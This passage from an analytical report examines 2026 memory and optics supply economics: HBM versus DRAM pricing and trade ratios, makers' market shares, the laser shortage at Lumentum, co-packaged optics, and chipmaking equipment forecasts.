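The other clue comes from TrendForce, which expects eight-chip stacks to cost 10–20% more per bit than 12-chip stacks because fewer bits share the cost of the base die (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). If the rest of the price is proportional to the number of memory chips, the fixed part would be 20–40% of the price of a 12-chip stack, or at least 70 cents per gigabit at the prices forecast for 2027. That figure includes the maker's profit, so a reasonable assumption for the extra cost is 30 cents per gigabit, or about $86 for a 36-gigabyte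 stack.

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the research firm Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. HBM was slightly cheaper than this average, so conventional DRAM must have averaged about $1.92. The lowest acceptable HBM price was therefore 3 × $1.92 + $0.30, or $6.06. The table repeats the calculation for other prices.

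| Conventional price per gigabit | Lowest HBM price, trade ratio of 3 | Lowest HBM price, trade ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 (typical before the boom) | $1.05 | $1.30 |
| $0.54 (DDR5 chip, October 2025) | $1.92 | $2.46 |
| $1.92 (average, third quarter of 2026) | $6.06 | $7.98 |
| $3.00 (DDR5 chip, September 2026) | $9.30 | $12.30 |

The DDR5 prices are based on the contract price of a 16-gigabit chip, which rose from $8.70 to $48 in 11 months. Large customers with long-term agreements pay less, so the average in the third row is a better guide to what a maker would earn from another wafer.

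HBM has sold for about $1.70 per gigabit on average in 2026, less than a third of the $6.06 floor. Even the top of TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027, $5.50, is below that floor. The makers are switching wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM, although by this rule they should do the reverse.

Memory makers keep producing HBM partly because they have promised it to customers for a year or more ahead, and because their stacking machines are of little use for anything else. They may also expect conventional DRAM prices to fall. The formula also assumes that a maker can sell more conventional DRAM without lowering its price, which isn't true of companies this large.

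Suppose a 1% increase in the supply of conventional DRAM would lower its price by 2%. Samsung has about 38% of DRAM revenue, so for every $100 of conventional DRAM it added, it would lose $76 on what it already sells and gain only $24 overall. Its lowest acceptable HBM price would therefore fall from $6.06 to about $1.70. Micron, with about 21% of the market, would gain $58, and its lowest acceptable HBM price would be about $3.60. These results depend heavily on how far the price of conventional DRAM would fall. If it fell by 1% instead of 2%, Samsung's lowest acceptable HBM price would be about $3.90. Still, the largest maker would lose the most by adding conventional DRAM, so it has the strongest reason to keep making HBM.

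### Why HBM prices lag behind

In 2025 HBM was clearly the better business. HBM3E sold for four to five times as much per bit as server DDR5, well above the trade ratio, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

Memory makers usually set HBM prices for a year at a time but renegotiate conventional DRAM prices much more often. By 17 December 2025, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. Contract prices for conventional DRAM then almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026. HBM contract prices for 2026 had fallen, which held back the average price at SK hynix, the maker with the largest share of HBM in its output.

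When HBM sells for $1.70 per gigabit, conventional DRAM is more profitable if it sells for more than about 47 cents per gigabit. TrendForce estimates that a wafer of chips for 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules began to bring in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM in the first quarter of 2026. HBM uses about 22% of DRAM wafers but brings in only about 8% of DRAM revenue at this year's average prices, so a conventional wafer brings in roughly three times as much revenue as an HBM wafer.

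Sources still disagree about whether HBM or conventional DRAM costs more. Tom's Hardware reported in August that HBM cost about five times as much as DDR5, but that looks like the 2025 price ratio. Five times the current conventional price would be almost $10 per gigabit. TechInsights found in June that the two cost about the same, which fits the other price data much better.

When HBM contracts come up for renewal, a maker can point to what the same wafers would earn as DDR5. At a trade ratio of three, a rise in the conventional DRAM price from $1.00 to $1.50 raises the lowest acceptable HBM price from $3.30 to $4.80. The threat to switch is credible because some makers had already begun moving capacity to DDR5 by late 2025. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) also links the rise in DDR5 prices to the company's leverage over HBM4.

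Talks about 2027 supply began in the second quarter of 2026 and were nearly finished in October. Micron said in September that it had sold most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices, and it expected the profitability gap between HBM and conventional DRAM to narrow (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*).

TrendForce forecasts an average HBM price of $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. Assuming 30 cents of extra packaging cost and a trade ratio of three, meaning that a gigabit of HBM uses the wafer capacity of three gigabits of conventional DRAM, a maker would earn the same from conventional DRAM at $1.13 per gigabit. Conventional prices would have to fall about 40% from their third-quarter average before HBM became the more profitable product again. If that happened during 2027, yearly contracts would protect makers from the falling prices, as they protected customers from rising prices in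 2026.

### What one HBM4 stack costs

A 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack contains 12 three-gigabyte memory chips. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so the stack holds 288 gigabits. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, a stack would cost $864 to $1,584. An accelerator with 288 gigabytes of memory needs eight stacks.

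| Price per gigabit | One 36-gigabyte stack | Eight stacks |
|---|---|---|
| $1.67 (average for all HBM, 2026) | $481 | $3,848 |
| $3.00 (lowest forecast for HBM4, 2027) | $864 | $6,912 |
| $3.70 (forecast average for all HBM, 2027) | $1,066 | $8,525 |
| $5.50 (highest forecast for HBM4, 2027) | $1,584 | $12,672 |

The two averages come from a TrendForce presentation in Seoul in November. Slightly earlier TrendForce figures were $1.74 for 2026 and $3.84 for 2027 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*). Both pairs imply that the average price will rise by a little over 120%.

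Part of that increase comes from a shift to more expensive products. HBM4 should make up 51% of shipments in 2027, and its successor, HBM4E, is expected to cost more than $5 per gigabit. The older HBM3E is also getting more expensive. The earlier forecast put it at $2.30 to $2.50 in 2027, 32–44% above the 2026 average for all HBM. HBM4's higher production costs also contribute, according to *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026).

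Customers don't all pay the same price. Son In-jun, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, said in October that Samsung was negotiating HBM4 prices from about $4 to the high $4 range per gigabit. The price of some of SK hynix's volume had reportedly risen from lower levels in early talks to the low $3 range. A 36-gigabyte stack would cost at least $1,150 at Samsung's prices and a little over $900 at $3.20 per gigabit. Neither company has confirmed these figures.

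Choosing a smaller stack reduces the price by a smaller percentage than the capacity. If a 12-chip stack costs $4 per gigabit, or $1,152 in total, and an eight-chip stack costs 10–20% more per gigabit, the eight-chip stack costs $845 to $922. The customer gets a third less memory and pays 20–27% less.

### Contract prices from 2025 to the end of 2026

DRAM prices began to rise sharply in the second half of 2025. Between September and November, Micron's average DRAM price rose by about 20%, while it shipped only slightly more bits. The biggest increases came in the first half of 2026.

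| Quarter | Change in conventional DRAM contract prices | Change in average HBM price | Total DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | – | – | about $54 billion |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | – | $97 billion |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | – | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | +8–13% | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10–15% | +15–20% | – |

All the figures come originally from TrendForce. The last two quarters' price changes are from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Second-quarter revenue is from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), and third-quarter revenue is from its *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The 2025 revenue is calculated from the 81% increase in the following quarter.

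The first three quarterly increases together made conventional DRAM 3.4 to 3.8 times as expensive as in the last quarter of 2025. Revenue grew 3.6-fold over the same period, so makers sold about the same amount of memory at a much higher price. If the fourth-quarter forecast is right, contract prices will end 2026 at about four times their level a year earlier.

Counterpoint's figures show the same pattern over a full year. Third-quarter DRAM revenue rose by 369% from a year earlier, to just under $200 billion, while shipments grew by about 4%. Revenue a year earlier was therefore about $43 billion. Selling 4% more bits at the old prices would have added less than $2 billion, so higher prices account for the other $155 billion or so of the increase. The average price per gigabit must have multiplied by about 4.5, from roughly 42 cents to $1.90.

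TechRadar describes the 4% growth in shipments as annual in one place and as "in the quarter" in another. In December 2025 Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by about 20% in 2026, which would be hard to reconcile with 4% over a year. Even if shipments had grown by 20%, the average price would have multiplied by 3.9.

Counting bits also understates how much the factories produced. At a trade ratio of three, raising HBM's share of wafers from 18% to 22% reduces total DRAM bits by 3%, so shipments don't reflect all of the growth from newer manufacturing processes.

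Older memory became expensive too. In October an eight-gigabit chip of DDR4, the previous PC standard, reached a record $27.50, or $3.44 per gigabit, about twice the average price of HBM in 2026. In shops, a common 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost about $392 in August, up from $110–140 a year earlier.

Price increases slowed in the third quarter even though supply hadn't caught up with demand, mainly because buyers of consumer memory couldn't pass on more of the cost. Price ceilings in long-term agreements also now cover nearly half of purchases. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%, and memory makers directed more of their output to servers. Micron had an 88% margin on consumer memory, yet its client business was its only unit to ship less than in the previous period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

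HBM production uses wafers that could otherwise go to conventional DRAM, but it is only one cause of the shortage. Demand for conventional server memory has also grown, partly because AI agents do much of their work on ordinary processors. That growth is why HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter even though HBM revenue nearly doubled.

### Samsung, SK hynix and Micron

SK hynix leads in HBM, while Samsung leads in DRAM as a whole.

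| | HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | HBM shipments, 2026 | HBM shipments, 2027 (forecast) | All DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 50% | 47% | 39% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 33% | 32% | 40% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 18% | 20% | 21% | 20.6% |

All the HBM figures come from Counterpoint. Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages* gives the revenue shares, and 권 gives the shipment shares. Counterpoint forecasts that Samsung will pass SK hynix by one percentage point in 2027, but that margin is too small to treat Samsung's lead as settled. Son expects Samsung to lead in revenue as well, helped by its higher HBM4 prices.

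Before ordering HBM in volume, each large accelerator designer tests a maker's samples for speed, heat and reliability, first alone and then beside its own chip. This qualification can take many months. Samsung lost ground in HBM3E because its stacks took much longer than SK hynix's to pass Nvidia's tests.

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are more closely matched in HBM4. Samsung began mass production in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *2Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026). Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin in March and said in June that it was increasing output about twice as fast as it had with its 12-chip HBM3E stacks. SK hynix has the largest share of HBM shipments this year and has been renegotiating HBM4 prices with some customers. Makers rarely publish test results, so volume shipments are better evidence of qualification than sample announcements.

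Samsung's main advantage is its ability to expand. Industry estimates suggest it will start about 250,000 HBM wafers a month in 2027, up from about 180,000 this year. HBM4 and HBM4E should account for about 80% of its HBM shipments, twice their share in 2026. Chen (2026), in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*, reports that Samsung is also expected to expand the newer DRAM process it uses for HBM4. Samsung could make the whole stack itself, while SK hynix depends on TSMC for the base die. That dependence might limit SK hynix's output if advanced logic stays scarce, but it also links SK hynix closely to the company that packages most accelerators.

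Micron is the smallest of the three makers in both HBM and DRAM overall. Its HBM share is forecast to barely change in 2027, so its HBM shipments should grow about as fast as the market.

### How the shortage reached NAND flash

NAND flash, used for storage, is a different kind of chip from DRAM, so HBM doesn't take its wafers directly. But both are made in the same kind of cleanroom, the dust-free space inside a chip factory. On its June 2026 investor call, Micron said the industry was moving cleanroom space from NAND to DRAM, which limits the growth of NAND supply.

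Demand rose at the same time, as AI services that search documents and store earlier results for reuse need a lot of fast storage. TrendForce expects cloud providers and other businesses to need over 80% more solid-state drive capacity in 2026 than in 2025. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that makers have already committed most of the additional supply.

NAND contract prices should rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter, but only the increases for data-centre drives are expected to accelerate. Phone makers are using up old stock, PC brands are fitting smaller drives, and retailers can't pass on much more of the cost. The price of one widely followed NAND chip stayed at $30.61 in October, after rising for 21 months in a row.

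## Optical chips and the links between accelerators

High-bandwidth memory keeps a single accelerator supplied with data, but a large AI model runs on thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results. The links between them are still mostly copper within a rack and mostly optical between racks, and the lasers for the optical links are now scarce too.

### Where copper stops working

Signal losses in a copper cable compound with length. If one metre of cable lets through a tenth of the signal's power, two metres let through a hundredth and three metres a thousandth. The loss per metre also rises with frequency, so faster copper links have to be shorter. Without extra electronics, copper reaches two or three metres at 100 gigabits a second per lane (one data channel) and little more than one metre at 200. Glass fibre loses only about 8% of the light per kilometre at a wavelength common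 in data centres.

Scale-up links make nearby accelerators work as one machine, scale-out links join these machines into a cluster, and scale-across links connect separate data centres. Copper is cheap and uses little power, so designers use it wherever the distance is short enough. Nvidia's first 72-GPU rack had about 5,000 copper cables for its scale-up links. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that optical links would have added about 20 kilowatts to the 120 the rack used.

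### Inside a transceiver

Most optical links begin and end in a transceiver, a small module that plugs into a server or switch. An 800-gigabit module usually has eight lanes of 100 gigabits a second, and a 1.6-terabit module has eight lanes of 200. At the sending end, a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the electrical signal, and a modulator uses that signal to vary the brightness of a laser beam. At the receiving end, a detector turns the light back into an electric current, and a second DSP corrects errors.

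| Part | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Laser | Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric, Sumitomo Electric |
| Modulator | The laser makers, or foundries such as Tower Semiconductor |
| Detector | Coherent, Broadcom, or the same foundries |
| Signal-processing chip | Marvell, Broadcom |
| Assembly | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent, Lumentum, Fabrinet |

Which supplier makes the modulator depends on which of two common designs the module uses. An electro-absorption modulated laser, or EML, combines the laser and modulator on one chip, and a module needs one for each lane. In silicon photonics, a simpler continuous-wave laser shines steadily into a silicon chip that contains the modulators. One such laser can serve several lanes, so an eight-lane module may need only two or four.

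### Transceivers per accelerator

Nvidia's published DGX SuperPOD design for its H100 generation connects 1,016 GPUs in 127 servers. The servers plug into 32 "leaf" switches, and 16 "spine" switches connect the leaf switches to one another. Each GPU has a 400-gigabit connection, and one 800-gigabit module handles two such connections. If every link is optical, the main network needs this many modules:

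| Location | Modules |
|---|---|
| 127 servers, 4 each | 508 |
| 32 leaf switches, 32 each | 1,024 |
| 16 spine switches, 32 each | 512 |
| **Total** | **2,044** |

In the H100 design, a network with two layers of switches needs two optical modules per GPU. Larger clusters need a third layer, which adds roughly one more module per GPU. Newer accelerators also have faster connections. Vera Rubin gives each GPU 1.6 terabits a second, four times as much as the H100 design, so a two-layer network needs four 1.6-terabit modules per GPU.

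Module prices are mostly private. If an 800-gigabit module is assumed to cost $1,000, optics would cost $2,000 per accelerator with two layers of switches and $3,000 with three. In the earlier example, the cloud provider paid $36,000 for an accelerator's share of a server. Optics would make up 5–8% of the combined cost of that share and the optics, excluding switches. If lasers make up a tenth of the module's price, they account for less than 1% of that total. Doubling their price would barely affect the cost of the system, whereas memory is now one of its largest costs.

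Some clusters use optical circuit switches, which redirect light with tiny mirrors or similar devices without converting it into electricity. Replacing the spine switches in Nvidia's design with optical ones would eliminate 512 modules, a quarter of the total. But optical circuit switches change connections slowly and can't route individual packets of data, so they suit only networks with predictable traffic. Lumentum expected to sell more than $100 million of them in the third quarter of 2026.

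### The laser shortage

Silicon produces light very poorly, so makers build these lasers on wafers of indium phosphide. The crystals are brittle and hard to grow in large sizes. Many production lines still use wafers three or four inches across, compared with about 12 inches for advanced logic. A 12-inch wafer has 16 times the area of a three-inch one.

Larger wafers therefore help a lot. Lumentum has been moving from three-inch wafers to four-inch ones, which have 78% more area, according to StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a call transcript from August 2025. Coherent started the first six-inch indium phosphide line in Sherman, Texas, that summer. AllMind's *COHR Q1 2026 Earnings Call* quotes the company as saying that a six-inch wafer yields more than four times as many chips as a three-inch one "at less than half the cost", presumably per chip.

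Yield matters to the buyer as well as the laser maker. If a module has eight lasers and each has a 97% chance of working properly, 78% of modules will pass their tests. If the chance is 99.5%, the share rises to 96%. Lumentum says its lasers vary so little that customers get better yields and pay a premium for them.

The shortage at Lumentum has lasted more than a year:

| Date | What Lumentum reported |
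|---|---|
| November 2025 | EML supply 25–30% below demand, first price increases |
| February 2026 | Long-term agreements for all EML capacity to the end of 2027 |
| May 2026 | A gap of more than 30%, with customers on allocation |
| August 2026 | No improvement in EMLs, and a much larger shortfall in high-power lasers |
| October 2026 | Sold out through 2029 |

The first two rows come from StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿* and *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. MarketBeat is the source for May, and StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* is the source for the August call. Chief executive Michael Hurlston made the October statement to Bloomberg, and it appears in *Lumentum Shares Jump as CEO Says Orders Sold Out to 2029* (Holloway, 2026).

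A 30% gap means Lumentum can deliver 70 lasers for every 100 that customers want. It expects to ship over 50% more EMLs in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier but still fall well short of demand. If the gap is still about 30% by then, demand will have grown by 50–60% in a year. Some of that growth may not reflect real need, because buyers often over-order during a shortage.

New capacity takes about two years even when the building already exists. Lumentum took over a working factory in Greensboro, North Carolina, that makes chips from gallium arsenide, and is converting it to indium phosphide. The company has to order and install new reactors, which grow the thin layers of crystal that produce the light. It expects the first revenue in early 2028 and full production at the end of that year or in 2029. Meanwhile, it is adding machines at two factories in Japan.

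The bare wafers could become a bottleneck too. In the spring Lumentum thought it had enough, but by August demand for high-power lasers had grown so much that it signed a supply agreement with AXT, an American company that makes its wafers in China. Hurlston said supply was sufficient for now but might not be in a quarter or two. AXT needs Chinese permits to export indium phosphide, so the agreement doesn't guarantee delivery.

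### Customers pay for the factories

Accelerator makers have good reason to finance laser factories, because a missing laser that costs a few dollars can delay a system worth tens of thousands. In March 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a $2 billion investment in Lumentum, along with a multibillion-dollar purchase commitment and rights to future capacity. The same day, it announced a $2 billion investment in Coherent, also with a purchase commitment and capacity rights (NVIDIA, 2026). Neither agreement is exclusive, but *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026) reports that the two companies hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity.

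Lumentum's capital expenditure was $167 million in the quarter to June. Nvidia's $2 billion would cover three years at that rate, though spending is likely to rise as Lumentum fits out its Greensboro site.

Other buyers are contributing through supply contracts. Lumentum has 70–80% of the market for pump lasers, which power the amplifiers in long-distance fibre links, and it plans to quadruple shipments over several quarters. Makers of network equipment have signed agreements, mostly for three years, that help pay for the expansion. Most are take-or-pay contracts, so the customer must pay for the agreed volume even if it doesn't want the lasers. In November Lumentum won an order for a new optical system with more than $5 billion of purchase commitments, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026). Lumentum's total revenue in the year to June was $3.0 billion.

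### Who keeps the margin

Lumentum's adjusted gross margin reached 53.2% in the quarter to September, according to 金融界's *Lumentum第一财季营收12.60亿美元超预期净利4.611亿美元* (2026). Coherent, which sells more finished modules and a wider range of other products, had an adjusted margin of 40.2% in the quarter to June, according to Zhitong Finance's *Coherent (COHR.US) Q4 conference call*. Among the assemblers, Innolight's gross margin was a little over 40% in late 2025 and Eoptolink's was in the high 40s. Marvell's adjusted margin was then about 60% and Broadcom's was in the high 70s, but both figures are company-wide, and Broadcom's includes its software.

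Signal-processor designers probably have the highest gross margins among module suppliers, although they spend heavily on designing each new generation. Assemblers have done better than one might expect, given that they buy their scarcest part from other companies. The largest assemblers design their own silicon photonics chips, which lets them keep some of the modulator's value and switch to continuous-wave lasers when EMLs are unavailable. Lumentum has seen customers use whichever laser they can get.

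Lumentum offers the best comparison of profit on chips and assembly because it sells both. It has taken its first order for a module that contains several high-power lasers. The module sells for much more than the lasers alone, at a margin below theirs but above the company average. Among the lasers, EMLs remain more profitable than continuous-wave lasers, but Lumentum has narrowed the gap by making continuous-wave lasers smaller so that more fit on each wafer.

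Lumentum's pricing power has been modest compared with the memory makers'. Its adjusted gross margin rose by 12.6 percentage points in the year to June, and Hurlston said that in the latest quarter a shift towards more profitable products had helped more than higher prices. Quarterly revenue grew from about $534 million to $1.263 billion in the year to September, according to SmartArena's *Lumentum v prvom fiškálnom štvrťroku viac než zdvojnásobil tržby* (2026). Adjusted operating profit rose from about $100 million to $534 million, an increase equal to 60% of the extra revenue. The equivalent figure at SK hynix was 90%, because most of its growth came from price increases.

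Laser makers can raise prices only so far, even though lasers are a small part of a system's cost, because they sell to a few very large buyers, often under agreements signed before the shortage got worse. Silicon photonics also limits the price of EMLs, at least for 1.6-terabit modules. Lumentum expects EMLs to become more competitive again in the next generation, at 3.2 terabits, where silicon modulators lose some of their advantages.

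Chinese companies are building indium phosphide factories too. Hurlston says they have had no effect on Lumentum so far, and that some of those announcing large volumes aren't yet delivering lasers. He has an interest in playing down new competitors, but qualifying with large customers does take time. Continuous-wave lasers are simpler, and are probably the easiest for the Chinese companies to make first.

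### Moving the optics beside the chip

In a conventional switch, the electrical signal crosses the circuit board to reach a transceiver at the front panel. At high speeds it arrives so distorted that the DSP has to repair it, which takes power. Co-packaged optics (CPO) puts the modulators and detectors in the same package as the switch or accelerator chip. The signal then travels a much shorter distance and doesn't need a separate DSP. The lasers usually stay outside in a replaceable module, because heat shortens their lives and a laser that failed inside would ruin an expensive package.

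Nvidia said in 2025 that its co-packaged optics (CPO) switches would be 3.5 times as power-efficient as switches with plug-in modules and would need a quarter as many lasers. Near-packaged optics (NPO), an intermediate design, puts the optical parts on the circuit board next to the chip. It is easier to manufacture than CPO but less efficient.

The biggest opportunity is in scale-up links, which carry far more data than scale-out links. A Vera Rubin GPU can send 14.4 terabits a second to other GPUs in its rack, nine times as much as it can send over the scale-out network. Carrying that traffic through 1.6-terabit plug-in modules would take nine modules at each end. At 25 watts each, those 18 modules would use 450 watts per GPU, so copper will be hard to replace here without something like co-packaged optics (CPO).

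Different suppliers would gain and lose from the change:

- **Laser makers** need to sell more powerful lasers at higher prices, because each link uses fewer. If a switch needs a quarter as many, each must cost four times as much to bring in the same revenue. New scale-up links would add sales that copper suppliers have today.
- **Signal-processor designers** would lose part of their market. Broadcom is better protected because it sells CPO switches itself, and Marvell has bought Celestial AI, a start-up that makes optical links for accelerators.
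- **Module assemblers** would lose plug-in modules but could make optical parts and laser modules for the new systems.
- **TSMC and Nvidia** would gain, TSMC by packaging the optics with the logic and Nvidia by selling optics as part of its switches.

CPO is still little used. Meta has tested Broadcom's CPO switches for the equivalent of more than a million hours on a single 400-gigabit port, without the brief link failures that interrupt AI training. CoreWeave, Lambda and the Texas Advanced Computing Center announced in late 2025 that they would install Nvidia's CPO switches. These are scale-out systems, and in May 2026 Converge Digest's *lumentum revenue soars 90 as ai data center optics drive record quarter* described scale-up CPO as still in its infancy.

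Lumentum's sales help measure the progress of CPO, since its high-power lasers are already going into CPO systems. It expected about $50 million of revenue from these lasers in the last quarter of 2026, roughly 3% of the $1.575–1.625 billion it forecasts for the whole company. It expects their quarterly revenue to exceed $100 million for the first time in early 2027. Large shipments for scale-up systems should begin in the second half of 2027, and customers should install them in 2028. NPO is on a similar schedule. Both CPO and NPO need new accelerators and racks, so cloud providers can't simply add them to existing machines, and plug-in transceivers will remain the main product for at least another year.

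### The collapse of 2001

The optical industry has been through a boom like this before. In the late 1990s telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many expected it to double every few months. Engineers were also learning to send dozens of colours of light through a single fibre, so each fibre could carry far more data and most of the new fibre stayed unused. Customers who had ordered extra parts because they feared a shortage cancelled those orders when demand weakened.

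JDS Uniphase, which Lumentum was part of until 2015, was one of the largest suppliers:

| Year to June | JDS Uniphase revenue |
|---|---|
| 2001 | $3.2 billion |
| 2002 | $1.1 billion |
| 2003 | $0.7 billion |

The company's revenue fell by 79% in two years. It also lost $56 billion in the 2001 financial year, mostly because it wrote down the value of businesses it had bought with its own highly priced shares. A 79% fall from Lumentum's latest quarter would reduce its quarterly revenue to $265 million, half of what it was a year ago.

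Today's customers are much stronger financially. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta have large existing businesses, while many of the telecom companies needed new loans to survive. Cloud providers also connect most transceivers to accelerators soon after buying them, so they can't build up as much unused capacity as the telecom companies had in fibre in 2001. In that boom, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to their customers. Nvidia has instead invested in its suppliers Lumentum and Coherent, although it has also guaranteed some of its customers' obligations.

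Other features are less reassuring. The cloud providers' free cash flow has fallen sharply, and a take-or-pay contract protects the supplier only if the customer can pay. Better technology could again reduce the number of parts needed, through silicon photonics, larger wafers or CPO. Much of the new laser capacity will also arrive at about the same time. Lumentum's three-year pump-laser agreements from 2026 will start to expire in 2029, just as Greensboro is due to reach full production.

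## Chipmaking equipment

Makers of memory, logic and lasers all need more machines to produce more chips. They buy most of their machines to expand production, so machine sales swing much more than chip sales.

### Why a slowdown hits equipment makers hardest

A chipmaker orders machines either to replace old ones or to add capacity:

**machine orders = replacement + addition to capacity**

Suppose an industry needs one machine per unit of chip output and replaces 5% of its machines every year. Its output grows 20% a year at first, then 10%.

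| Year | Machines at start | Added | Replaced | Orders | Change in orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 25 | – |
| 2 | 120 | 24 | 6 | 30 | +20% |
| 3 | 144 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 21.6 | −28% |
| 4 | 158.4 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 23.8 | +10% |

In the third year chip output still rises by 10%, but machine orders fall by 28%. Orders shrink if growth slows from 20% to less than 16%. If output stopped growing, chipmakers would order 7.2 machines, 76% fewer than the year before. Growth of 22% in the third year instead of 20% would raise orders by 30%. Economists call this effect the accelerator principle, a term unrelated to AI accelerators.

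Replacing old machines makes equipment orders steadier. Orders would fall by 20% in the third year if chipmakers replaced 10% of their machines each year, compared with 40% if they replaced none. Many machines run for 20 years or more, so replacement is usually a small part of orders.

The model leaves out upgrades. A chipmaker that converts a production line to a newer process buys machines even if the line handles no more wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also adds to orders, because each bit takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of conventional DRAM. But chipmakers order for the growth they expect a year or two ahead, so a weaker forecast can reduce orders while chip sales are still strong.

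The industry's last clear equipment slump was in 2019. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, wrote of "Dark Clouds" in a December 2018 headline and of spending that "crawls out of slump" in another a year later, both listed in its *Fab Forecast Article Archive*.

### The machines and who makes them

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, a deposition machine adds a thin film of material, and a coater spreads a light-sensitive liquid over it. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating, and an etching machine removes the material that the pattern leaves uncovered. Inspection machines look for defects and check that each feature has the right size and position.

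| Machine | Leading firm | Main competitors | Strongest source of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Nikon and Canon, for older processes | Leading-edge logic |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | Screen | Leading-edge logic and DRAM |
| Deposition | Applied Materials | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Logic, DRAM and packaging |
| Etching | Lam Research | Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | DRAM, NAND and HBM |
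| Inspection and measurement | KLA | Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech | New logic processes |

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Leading-edge logic chips need EUV for many layers and DRAM for only a few, so ASML gains more from a new logic factory than from a memory factory of the same size. But DRAM makers are adding EUV layers with each generation. KLA, which makes inspection equipment, also depends heavily on new logic processes, because a chipmaker needs the most inspection while it is still working out why chips fail.

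DRAM stores data in deep, narrow capacitors that take a lot of etching and deposition to make. HBM also has through-silicon vias, which need more of both. This favours Lam, Applied and Tokyo Electron. Applied's DRAM revenue, which includes HBM packaging, rose 52% in the year to July, compared with 27% for all its chipmaking systems. Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) also forecasts growth of more than 70% in packaging equipment in calendar 2026.

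Lam has traditionally depended on memory, but its recent sales are more balanced. Foundries brought in 54% of its systems revenue in the quarter to March and memory makers 39%, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. Memory's share rose to 46% the next quarter, when NAND revenue doubled, according to TIKR's *What Lam Research’s Q4 Earnings Call Reveals About the 2027 Setup*. Lam may therefore gain almost as much from the shortage spreading to NAND as from HBM.

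HBM is also very good business for makers of test equipment, such as Advantest of Japan, because one bad chip can ruin a whole stack. Sales of test equipment rose by 55% in 2025, and SEMI (2026) expected a further rise of 31% this year, to $15.3 billion. The usual totals leave out these sales because they cover only wafer fabrication equipment.

### How much chipmakers are buying

SEMI's July forecast for wafer fabrication equipment, in billions of dollars, looks like this:

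| Use | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and logic | 65.6 | 78.0 | 92.1 | 104.7 |
| DRAM | 27.9 | 38.8 | 49.4 | 56.9 |
| NAND | 10.6 | 13.9 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
| Everything else | 12.8 | 13.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| **Total** | **116.9** | **143.9** | **175.3** | **200.0** |

Most of the 2025 and 2027 figures come from applying SEMI's growth rates to its 2026 figures, so they can be off by a tenth. DRAM equipment sales double in three years, and logic equipment sales rise by 60%. Logic sales still grow more in dollars, by about $39 billion compared with $29 billion for DRAM, because they start from a much higher level.

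SEMI's forecast of $165.9 billion for 2026 already looks too low. Sales of all chipmaking equipment, including test and packaging machines, reached a record $48.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than a year earlier and 21% more than in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). The growth rates imply sales of about $36.5 billion in the first quarter and about $126 billion in the first nine months. For the forecast to come true, sales would have to drop to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. If they stay at the third-quarter level, the year's total will be about $175 billion, 30% more than in 2025.

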